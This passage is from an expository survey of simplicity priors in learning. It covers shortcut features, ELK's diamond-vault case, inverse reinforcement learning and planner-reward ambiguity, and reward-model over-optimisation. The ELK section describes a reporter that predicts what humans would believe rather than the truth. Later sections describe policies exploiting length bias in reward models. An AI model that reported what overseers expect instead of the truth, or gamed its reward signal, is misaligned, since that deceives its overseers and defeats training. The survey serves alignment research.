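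Some invented code lengths illustrate both switches. A colour rule with 75% accuracy leaves 0.81 bits to encode per label, and a perfect shape rule leaves none. If the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives a shorter total code after 1,000 / 0.81, or about 1,230 images. With the flipped labels, the shape rule leaves 0.61 bits per label. If the watermark rule takes 3,000 more bits to describe than the shape rule, it gives a shorter total code after about 4,900 images. With a very small training set, no rule saves as many bits as its description takes, and Marty and colleagues consider memorising the examples rational in that case.

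The researchers trained small networks from scratch on training sets of many sizes to find where the networks switched from one feature to another. They shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all settings. Networks stopped relying on colour with less training data when colour was less reliable, and switched to the watermark with more training data when there were more watermark patterns to learn. The change was gradual, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt one.

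The high correlation is partly due to how Marty and colleagues measured length. They trained the same kind of network on data where only one feature was informative, and calculated the prequential length from how quickly the network learnt. A "simple" feature is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The lengths come from separate training runs, so the experiment was a real test, but it doesn't show that networks prefer features that are short in some other code.

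If reward models behave similarly, adding preference pairs could first improve generalisation and then worsen it. A small dataset might produce a reward model that relies on length, and a larger one might make accuracy worth learning. With still more data, the reward model might learn to recognise which group of judges labelled a pair, perhaps from the style of the prompt, and apply that group's tastes. This reward model would predict the existing labels best but could fail with new judges. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn, so a reward model built from a language model might make these switches with fewer pairs.

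### Outside the training domain

In these experiments, more data could expose the colour rule because the rule made mistakes on the training images, but some shortcuts make no mistakes in training. Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on every training input and has a shorter description. They study a minimum-description-length learner, which always returns the shortest rule consistent with its data.

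In one of their examples, the task is to decide whether a string consists of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Suppose the learner sees every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a rule that accepts just those two strings fits the data perfectly and may take fewer bits than a rule that counts. But the two-string rule rejects 000111 and every longer string that qualifies.

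Within the training domain, such a shortcut does little harm. The intended rule is one of the candidates, so the learner never returns a longer rule, and the guarantee for the rule it returns is at least as good as the guarantee for the intended rule.

Yang and colleagues studied what happens outside the domain by comparing two ways of training a language model to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1). The chain-of-thought model reads the whole record of the calculation at every step. The recursive model opens a separate context for each subproblem and reads only that context. Yang and colleagues prove that, for new expressions of the same kind, reading the full record worsens the guarantee by at most a constant factor, apart from a fixed overhead.

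They also prove that a shorter rule can give wrong answers on other inputs. Suppose a rule that reads the full record fits the training data and is strictly shorter than the shortest rule that fits using only the subproblem. Then there is a training subproblem that the shorter rule answers correctly within its original record but incorrectly when the subproblem appears alone. If the rule instead gave the same answer in both settings for every training subproblem, it would also fit the data when it read only the subproblem. The recursive learner could then use it, so the shortest rule available to that learner would be no longer than this one, which contradicts the assumption.

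The experiments with six-layer networks showed a similar contrast. The chain-of-thought and recursive models were both at least 99.6% accurate on records up to the training length limit. On records up to 25% longer, the chain-of-thought model was 79.0% accurate and the recursive model was 99.3% accurate. On records more than five times the limit, their accuracies were 9.7% and 76.4%, respectively.

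Yang and colleagues then planted six shortcuts in the training data, such as an intermediate value that always equalled the final answer. When they broke the link between shortcut and answer at test time, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and between 69.7% and 99.3% of its answers matched the shortcut. The recursive model couldn't read the planted signals, and its accuracy stayed between 86.0% and 99.7%. These networks learnt by gradient descent and did not search for the shortest rule, so the results support the theorem's account without testing it directly. The shortcuts were planted, so the experiment doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary data. Limiting the information the model could read helped, but a stronger preference for short rules would not have done so in the cases the theorem covers, because there the unwanted rule is the shorter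 one.

### Why expect the right rule to be short?

In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued that a common form of Occam's razor is false, namely the claim that, of two hypotheses with the same training error, the simpler one is likely to have the lower true error. He did not object to preferring simple hypotheses for convenience. Sterkenburg (2023) recounts in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that Domingos relied partly on no-free-lunch theorems, which state that all learners do equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

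*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem with functions that take seven yes-or-no values and return yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128 functions. Whatever the training examples, exactly half of the functions that fit them return "yes" on any given new input. Averaged over all the functions, every learner, including one that prefers short rules, is therefore wrong on half of new inputs.

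The usual reply is that real problems are not a random draw from all possible functions. In any fixed code, at most 2^40 of the 2^128 functions can have descriptions of 40 bits or fewer, which is one function in 2^88. An average over all functions is therefore almost entirely an average over functions with no pattern to find. When Mingard and colleagues looked at simpler target functions, both a deep network and a learner restricted to simple hypotheses did better than chance. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, also argue that the no-free-lunch theorems assume there is no structure to exploit. They say that if the world is biased towards structure, choosing the simplest consistent theory provably works.

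This reply is convincing about prediction, given how well networks predict in practice. Under it, the preference for short rules still depends on an assumption about the world, as Domingos argued. The reply also concerns only the process that generates the labels. For preference pairs, that process includes the judges and their mistakes, so the simplest accurate rule could describe what judges believe.

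### Reporting what a model knows

The Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where this matters. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor forecasts what the cameras will show after each possible plan, and the system chooses plans whose forecasts look good to people. A plan that lets a thief replace the diamond with a fake can look just as good as one that stops the thief. However, the predictor has to model what would happen in order to forecast the video, so its internal state may contain evidence of the theft.

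Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training another network, the reporter, to read this internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The training data include only situations that people understand well enough to label reliably. At least two kinds of reporter would fit these data. A direct translator converts the predictor's inferences into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers on the training data, so they have the same loss. But if a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

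One proposal is to penalise complex reporters in the hope that the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator. To examine it, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are graphs whose nodes stand for facts about the world and whose arrows show which facts depend on which. The human simulator has to find the video and the plan in the predictor's net and copy how people draw conclusions from them. The direct translator doesn't have to copy human inference, but it has to compute each human concept from the predictor's nodes. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, for example, the translator must search those points to find the diamond.

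Which reporter is simpler therefore depends on the predictor. Suppose human inference takes 5 million bits to describe and people use 100,000 concepts. If each concept takes 20 bits to translate, the direct translator takes 2 million bits and the penalty favours it. If a larger predictor uses stranger concepts that take 200 bits each, the translator takes 20 million bits and the penalty favours the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a predictor with a huge number of nodes and arrows. A penalty on computing time also fails in this case, because simulating a person need not take more work as the predictor grows. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists severe mismatches between human concepts and the predictor's among the conditions that make the problem especially hard.

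Labelling mistakes further favour the human simulator. Suppose people answer 1% of a million training questions wrongly, in ways the human simulator predicts perfectly. In a two-part code, the direct translator needs about 81,000 additional bits to account for these mistakes, so its total code is longer than the human simulator's even if its own description is 50,000 bits shorter. More labels of the same kind increase the human simulator's advantage.

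Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising reporters that would work with many different predictors. A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor, while a human simulator only needs to locate the video and the plan. But a bad reporter could store a description of its own predictor, simulate a human when paired with that predictor, and output nonsense when paired with any other. This adds few bits if the predictor has a short description, and even a predictor with a huge number of nodes can have one. A physics simulation, for instance, can apply a few laws to a vast number of atoms.

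Another proposal is to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict, since the direct translator draws on more information. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also gives a counterexample to this proposal. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. If simulating a human is much simpler than translating, this strategy is also simpler than translating.

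These counterexamples show that the penalties can fail, but not how often they would. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however the predictor reasons, so they rejected a proposal if they found one plausible way it could fail. They also found it plausible that ordinary training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already done most of the computation it needs. In the Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano describes toy versions of the problem, such as a small grid world with a diamond and two cameras, and sees very little reason to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn in these cases.

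That article also describes a different approach, in which researchers would first find a mechanistic explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera in ordinary cases, where the diamond really is in the vault. For each new plan, they would then check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast. If a thief has left a fake, the cameras still show a diamond, but for a different reason. The approach needs a definition of "explanation" precise enough for a program to check, and the Alignment Research Center did not yet have one it considered adequate.

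## Can a preference for simple rewards reveal what a person wants?

Preference labels reflect judges' mistakes as well as their goals, which is one reason a network that simulates people can fit the labels better than one that reports the truth. Behaviour also reflects both, so learning someone's goals from their behaviour requires separating the goals from the mistakes. A preference for simple rewards is one way to attempt this.

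### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm searches for a reward function that explains observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the problem for an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps away count β^t times as much as an immediate one.

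One reason to learn a reward function instead of copying the policy is that it can also guide behaviour in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning. Google Maps researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

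Many rewards fit the same behaviour. If the only assumption is that the person acts optimally, a constant reward fits everything, because all policies earn the same total. Doubling every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged. A less obvious change, called potential shaping, takes any function Φ of the state and replaces the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over where the action might lead. Suppose β is 0.5 and Φ is 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. The new reward adds 10 for each step spent in the kitchen, but subtracts 5 from every action that leads there, including the action of staying. Along any path the additions and subtractions cancel, except for Φ at the starting state, which no action can change. The Bradley–Terry formula has a similar gap, since it can't detect an amount that depends only on the prompt. *A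 Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result for agents that choose better actions more often but not always: behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to such a Φ, however much data there is.

### Small rewards and prior probabilities

Ng and Russell's remedy was to look for a reward that makes the observed actions clearly better than the alternatives. Their method maximises the gap between the chosen action and the next best one, summed over states, while limiting the size of each reward. Subtracting λ times the total size of the rewards from this sum favours a sparse reward function, which is zero in most states (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

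For example, a bedroom, a hall and a kitchen lie in a row. A person always walks towards the kitchen and stays there, although they could walk the other way. With β = 0.5, and with the gap measured as the difference in long-run value between the rooms the two actions lead to, the gaps add up to

3 R(kitchen) − R(hall) − 2 R(bedroom)

Each reward can range from −1 to 1, and each unit of reward, positive or negative, adds a penalty of λ. With λ = 3.5, the best solution gives every room a reward of 0. With λ = 2.5, it gives the kitchen 1 and the other rooms 0. With λ = 1.5, it also gives the bedroom −1, and with λ = 0.5, it gives the hall −1 as well. So the same walk can mean that the person wants nothing, that they like the kitchen, or that they also dislike the bedroom, depending on the λ that the observer chooses.

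Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, point out other weaknesses of this method. It needs a good estimate of the person's policy, which is hard to get for states they rarely visit, and in some environments every action ties with another, so there is no gap to maximise. Their own approach is Bayesian. They put a prior over reward functions and assume that the person picks action a in state s with probability proportional to

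e^(η Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards. The number η measures how reliably the person picks the better action, and it has its own prior. The algorithm draws a reward function and a value of η, works out the policy they imply, and keeps or rejects the draw according to how probable it makes the observed actions. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis report that this recovers preferences accurately even from suboptimal behaviour, and that it finds policies that serve those preferences better than the person's own.

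This model of noisy choice rules out the constant reward, which would imply random behaviour. But if two rewards imply the same policy, every observation is equally probable under both, so the prior alone determines their relative odds. The model also excludes some explanations by assumption. If someone chooses tea over coffee 88% of the time, η times the difference in value is 2. They might like tea more by 1 point with η = 2, or by 2 points with η = 1. They might also like coffee more by 1 point with η = −2, which would mean they usually pick what they like less. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use a prior that allows only positive values of η, which excludes this last explanation.

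### Sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) explicitly use sparsity as a substitute for simplicity. They want to know whether a policy pursues any goal, and a convoluted reward function can make almost any policy look purposeful. A sparse reward function, which is non-zero for only a few transitions (moves from one state to another), takes fewer bits to specify. In an environment with 40 transitions and 8 bits per reward, listing every reward takes 320 bits. If only three rewards are non-zero, it takes about 13 bits to identify their transitions and 24 to state their values.

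Their procedure, uniform sparsity sampling, picks a number k at random, assigns random rewards to k randomly chosen transitions and zero to the rest, and finds a policy that is optimal for the result. They compare this with picking a policy completely at random. The goal-directedness of a policy π₀ is

G(π₀) = P(π₀ | sparse reward) / P(π₀ | random policy)

Nobody can compute these probabilities directly in a large environment, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two sources. If the classifier gives probability q that π₀ came from a sparse reward, then the goal-directedness G of π₀ is q / (1 − q). For example, a policy with q = 0.8 has a goal-directedness of 4.

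One study generated 10,000 small environments with 10 states and 4 actions each. The most useful feature for its classifier was whether the policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach. The study also fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on maths problems, computing the loss on one random token per answer, on ten, or on all of them. A classifier trained on the internal activations of the one-token and all-token models ranked models trained on a different maths dataset in the right order, with the ten-token models in between. This shows that the density of the training signal has a detectable effect on a model's activations, but not that the one-token models had simpler goals.

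Sparsity is also only a rough measure of description length. A reward of −1 for every move is as dense as possible but takes one short line to state. If a designer divides the kitchen into 100 positions, a reward for being in the kitchen goes from one non-zero entry to 100, although the person's goal hasn't changed.

### Planners and rewards

All these methods assume something about how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without such an assumption. They write behaviour as

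π = p(R)

where R is the person's reward function and p is their planner, a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. The observer knows the policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and has to work out p and R. A pair is compatible if p(R) equals the observed policy.

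For example, Ana eats cake when it is in sight and fruit when the cake is in the cupboard. Most people would say she wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation. This explanation is the first pair below, and the other pairs predict exactly the same behaviour.

| Planner | Reward | What an assistant maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the food with the highest reward, but always picks cake when it is in sight | 1 for fruit, 0 for cake | Put the cake away |
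| Rational: always picks the highest reward | 1 for whatever Ana does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Leave her alone |
| Does what Ana does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Anti-rational: always picks the lowest reward | −1 for whatever Ana does, 0 for anything else | Stop her doing what she would have done |
| Picks the food with the lowest reward, but always picks cake when it is in sight | −1 for fruit, 0 for cake | Leave the cake out |

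Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate. All three are built from the policy itself and contain no separate information about what Ana wants.

A no-free-lunch result shows that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores its input and returns the observed policy. More observation can't help, since the result holds even when the observer already knows everything the person would do.

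An assistant also can't protect itself by choosing a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one. Suppose the best policy earns 10 under some reward function R and the worst earns 0. A policy that earns 7 has a regret of 3. Under −R, the best policy earns 0 and this one earns −7, so its regret is 7. For any policy, the two regrets add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. Whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

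### Adding a preference for simplicity

The usual reply to a no-free-lunch result, here as in prediction, is to favour simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner–reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. According to their informal simplicity theorem, some degenerate pairs are simpler than the pair people would consider reasonable, and a pair with the opposite reward is about as simple as the reasonable one.

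The degenerate pairs are always close in length to the shortest compatible pair, whatever that pair is. Suppose the shortest pair takes a million bits. A program can apply that pair's planner to its reward to get the policy, then wrap the policy in a planner that ignores its input. If the code for these steps takes 100 bits, the resulting degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. The other two degenerate pairs need only slightly different wrappers.

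Degenerate pairs can be close to the minimum length and still be much less probable than the reasonable pair. In a prior based on code length, a 100-bit advantage means odds of 2^100 to 1, so the reasonable pair could still be strongly favored if it were the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore also requires the reasonable pair to be much longer than the minimum. They offer this as a conjecture, with qualitative arguments for it.

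Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable pair contains detailed information about bias. In an experiment they cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must specify the size of this error for each product and person. The degenerate pairs imply no errors or, for the anti-rational planner, the same error at every step. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that judgements about rationality depend on more than behaviour. American and Indian participants explained the same actions differently in one study, and people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive goals from behaviour without finding one.

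These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complicated, but the policy is complicated too, so the comparison depends on how many bits the reasonable pair needs beyond those that already produce the policy. If Ana's brain contains something like a goal and a planning process, the shortest program for her behaviour might describe both. The degenerate pairs would then have to include that program, and the reasonable pair would be slightly shorter than they are. Similarly, someone could replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists every event, and this "law" would need few extra bits if a program generated the list from the real laws. Few physicists would conclude from this that simplicity doesn't help find laws.

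How far the parallel holds depends on how brains work. A brain may have many interacting parts, none of which is clearly a reward, and people would then have to decide which parts count as goals and which as errors. The failure to find a simple derivation is only weak evidence for the conjecture, since nobody has a complete description of a person's policy to work from.

The proposition on opposite rewards doesn't need the conjecture. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats a reward R as p would treat −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, as in the first and last rows of the table. Two minus signs take only a few bits, so the two pairs have nearly the same length. Simplicity doesn't favour the pair written without minus signs, because the other pair can be rewritten as a program that minimises costs, which is no longer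 than one that maximises rewards. Ana's behaviour doesn't show whether the numbers inside her planner are costs or rewards, and an assistant that mistook one for the other would work against her.

Other measures of simplicity don't fix the method. Armstrong and Mindermann show that when running time is added to program length, the planner that ignores its reward is still almost as simple as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the two to be equally complex rules out the original degenerate pairs, but an observer could still use one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

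### The choice of language

The results hold only for languages that Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable. A language is c-reasonable if building a degenerate pair from any other pair, or reversing both signs, adds at most c bits to the description. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition for a small c, since finding the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop. But as with any description length, someone could pick a language that describes the reasonable pair in 1 bit.

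Choosing such a language would amount to assuming the answer, but a less extreme version may explain how people infer each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about rationality that they didn't learn from observation alone. With human concepts, explanations such as "wanted to but forgot" and "gave in to temptation" have short descriptions. A language model trained on human writing might also make such explanations short, which would help a reward model built from it. But this benefit would come from the human concepts, and a preference for short descriptions in a neutral language wouldn't provide it.

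### Stated preferences

A preference label is also behaviour, because a judge chose it. For reward models, the Bradley–Terry formula serves as the planner. It assumes that judges tend to pick the response they value more, and that their errors depend only on the difference in score. These assumptions exclude the degenerate and reversed pairs, so the theorem doesn't imply that ordinary reward models will learn the opposite of what people want.

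The formula doesn't separate values from systematic mistakes. Suppose judges care only about quality, but each extra word makes a response seem 0.005 points better. A response that is 1 point better in quality then ties with one that is 200 words longer. Judges who valued each extra word at 0.005 points and made no such mistake would produce the same labels. The reward model learns quality plus length in both cases, and no number of preference pairs can show whether the length term is a mistake. Asking the judges would help only if they could reliably report their own biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to doubt that.

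The distinction matters when a developer trains a language model to maximise the score, because the model would also learn to exploit the mistake. It doesn't matter for predicting which response judges will choose.

### Assumptions that restore identification

If the observer knows the planner, most of the ambiguity disappears. For an agent that follows the noisy-choice formula with a known η, the only ambiguity left comes from potential shaping, and observing the agent in a second environment can remove that too. In the kitchen example, shaping took 5 points off any action that led to the kitchen. If builders swap the doors, the altered reward still penalises the old door but not the new one, so it no longer predicts the same behaviour as the original. Observing an agent with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, can determine the reward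 up to a constant. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), a learner changes another agent's environment for this purpose, and tries to identify only the part of the reward that matters strategically.

Observing a person in more environments doesn't help reveal what they want when the planner is unknown, because behaviour across a hundred environments is still a policy, only longer, and the degenerate planner-reward pairs fit it equally well. Beliefs can also be hard to infer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies agents whose internal model of the world is only partly identifiable from their behaviour, which limits predictions about how they will act when conditions change.

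An observer can also allow for a short list of known biases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that infers preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or overvaluing immediate rewards. This works to the extent that the person's real errors are on the list. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to wrong rewards, and another result that in some continuous settings a tiny error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward.

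Schwarzer and colleagues avoid specifying a planner by collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known and training a network to predict the reward from the behaviour. They prove that, with enough data, the method does as well as any method could, provided that people behave the same way on new tasks as in the training set. It scored close to the maximum on an earlier benchmark of suboptimal behaviour, and on simulated robot tasks it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The known rewards replace the assumption about the planner. That is reasonable when a researcher sets the task, but it is hard to see where the known rewards would come from for someone's goals in life.

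In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) accept that several rewards may remain possible and choose the option with the best worst-case result across them. This is useful when the remaining rewards largely agree. It can't replace an assumption about the planner, because without one the set contains every reward function and its opposite, so the regret theorem applies.

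Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a goal and what counts as an error. One of their suggestions is to examine the agent's internal decision process. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. If her decision process estimates the strength of the hands from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she wants the money. If it judges from Bob's confidence that he has the better hand, and calls when she is likely to lose, she wants to please him. The two processes produce the same call through different steps, so a mechanistic explanation could distinguish them. The researcher would still have to show that the part labelled "chance of winning" tracks Alice's chance of winning.

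## Does limiting what a reward model can represent make it more reliable?

A reward model learns its judges' mistakes, such as a bias towards long answers, along with their values. A developer might try to prevent this by limiting what the reward model can learn. The crudest way is to use a smaller network, although parameter count is a poor guide to how complicated the function a network computes is. Other methods keep the network large and restrict the information that reaches the score.

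### Network size and over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a reward model's size affects over-optimisation. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges. This "gold" model scored the responses in 100,000 pairs, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labelled as preferred. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

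They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For both methods, they measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

As d increased, the gold score rose and then fell. These formulas fitted the curves:

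Best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β ln d)

Here α mainly controls the early rise and β controls how soon the gains run out. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and an invented β of 0.5, the peak is 1.36, at d = 2.7. If β falls to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79, at d = 4.5. With a larger proxy, the gold score therefore peaks after more optimisation and at a higher value.

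Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may learn that this holds at any length, and optimisation then lengthens answers past the point where it stops being true. Larger proxies seem to make fewer such errors. However, with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance.

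In these experiments, limiting a reward model's size made it less reliable. But the gold model's scores defined what counted as good, so the experiments left out the mistakes that human judges make. If the gold model had given padded answers higher scores, a proxy that copied this bias perfectly would have counted as an improvement.

### More recent evidence on size

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how much the number of comparisons M limits the achievable gain. In their theoretical model, the gold scores of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. If K is the permitted KL divergence, the average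 gain in gold score is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of N normal draws is roughly σ√(2 ln N) above the average. With N = 2pM and p = 0.01, the data therefore limit the gain to about 3.9σ for 100,000 comparisons and 4.5σ for a million. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), further optimisation can't raise this limit.

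Within the theoretical model, this bound applies however the developer uses the comparisons, so it holds for reward models of any size. Real reward models can also learn from comparisons about responses outside the dataset, which the theory rules out by assuming independent scores. The experiments still followed the predicted shape. As M rose from 600 to 300,000 with noiseless labels, a straight line in √(ln M) fitted the peak gold score with an R² between 0.97 and 0.99. A line in ln M fitted nearly as well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992 for the smallest proxy, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root.

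Other recent studies mostly agree that larger reward models perform better when the training recipe stays the same. *CodeScaler* (2026) trained reward models for programming with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which scored 78.8, 82.9 and 84.1 on RM-Bench, a standard test of reward models. Across different recipes, size predicts performance poorly. When used for reinforcement learning, the smallest CodeScaler model gave better average results on code benchmarks than a competing 7-billion-parameter reward model. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs in which one response was designed to exploit reward models. The models preferred the genuine response in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

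Accuracy on a fixed test set can also be a poor guide to how useful a reward model is for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied reward models that read two stories and write down which is better. Some wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and others gave only the verdict. A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the labels. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning reward models agreed with the gold model more often on the test pairs. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, language models trained with the verdict-only reward models reached a higher peak gold rating. The two kinds of reward model also had different training methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

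More training had a similar effect on a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters. A checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better language model than a later checkpoint with 82.3%. A larger judge still helped in this study. With a 4-billion-parameter language model, the peak gold rating rose from 1,488 with a verdict-only judge of the same size to 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. These ratings call for some caution because, in one setting, 94% of the best-rated model's stories began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger judge compare outputs from two settings, those from the verdict-only setting won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

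### Is the shortcut simpler than the preference?

If "longer is better" is a simpler function than the preference people intend, a smaller reward model should rely on it more. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a result of this kind from training reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and using each to train the same language model. The language model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers when trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, but its answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller language models also extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length when trained on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

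Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked at the shortcuts in more detail. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, is the probability that a reward model ranks a pair correctly when the pair was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.5. They trained a one-billion-parameter model 25 times on different subsets of the data, so that each pair was present in 20 runs and absent from five. They did this for two human preference datasets, PRISM (57,900 pairs) and COMMUNITY (137,000 pairs), then looked for features of the pairs that predicted the scores.

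The reward models applied "longer is better" to unfamiliar pairs and had to memorise the pairs that broke the rule. In PRISM, the pairs that they memorised heavily and generalised to poorly often had a very brief preferred answer, sometimes a single word. Similarly, the reward models readily generalised to preferring answers that complied with the request over refusals. In two-part code terms, such a reward model has learnt a short rule and a list of exceptions. The list doesn't help with new pairs, so the reward model has only the rule for scoring a language model's new answers.

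Other memorised features came from the way researchers had built the datasets. The responses in PRISM came from 21 language models, and which model wrote a response predicted memorisation better than anything except how strongly the judge had preferred one response. The reward models had learnt to favour the style of the more popular models and memorised cases where a judge disagreed. In COMMUNITY, reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or choice of topics, but almost all of this group had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

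These findings are associations, and the estimates of generalisation are noisy because each pair was left out of only five runs. A reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions, so moderately increasing model size doesn't seem to remove the problem.

A preference for length is probably simpler than the intended preference, because a program can count words in one line but needs more to judge accuracy or relevance. Recognising 21 writing styles or a wave of recruits is not obviously simple, and resembles the watermark rule from the digit experiments, which took many examples to learn. A limit on complexity might therefore suppress memorised artefacts while strengthening the bias towards length. Pretraining complicates this, since a language model may already recognise writing styles. The evidence is indirect because none of these studies measured the description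 length of the competing rules.

### Restricting information in a large network

A developer can also keep a large network and limit how much of its internal state affects the score. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, do this with a method called InfoRM. The network converts each response into a set of noisy numbers, Z, and computes the score from Z alone. Training aims to maximise

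I(Z; preference) − β I(Z; response)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Z should predict the label while keeping as little as possible about the responses, and a larger β makes the bottleneck tighter.

Neither quantity is feasible to compute directly in a large network, so Miao and colleagues adapt an earlier method that replaces them with bounds. Any formula q that predicts the label from Z gives a lower bound on the useful information:

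I(Z; preference) ≥ H(preference) + E[log q(preference | Z)]

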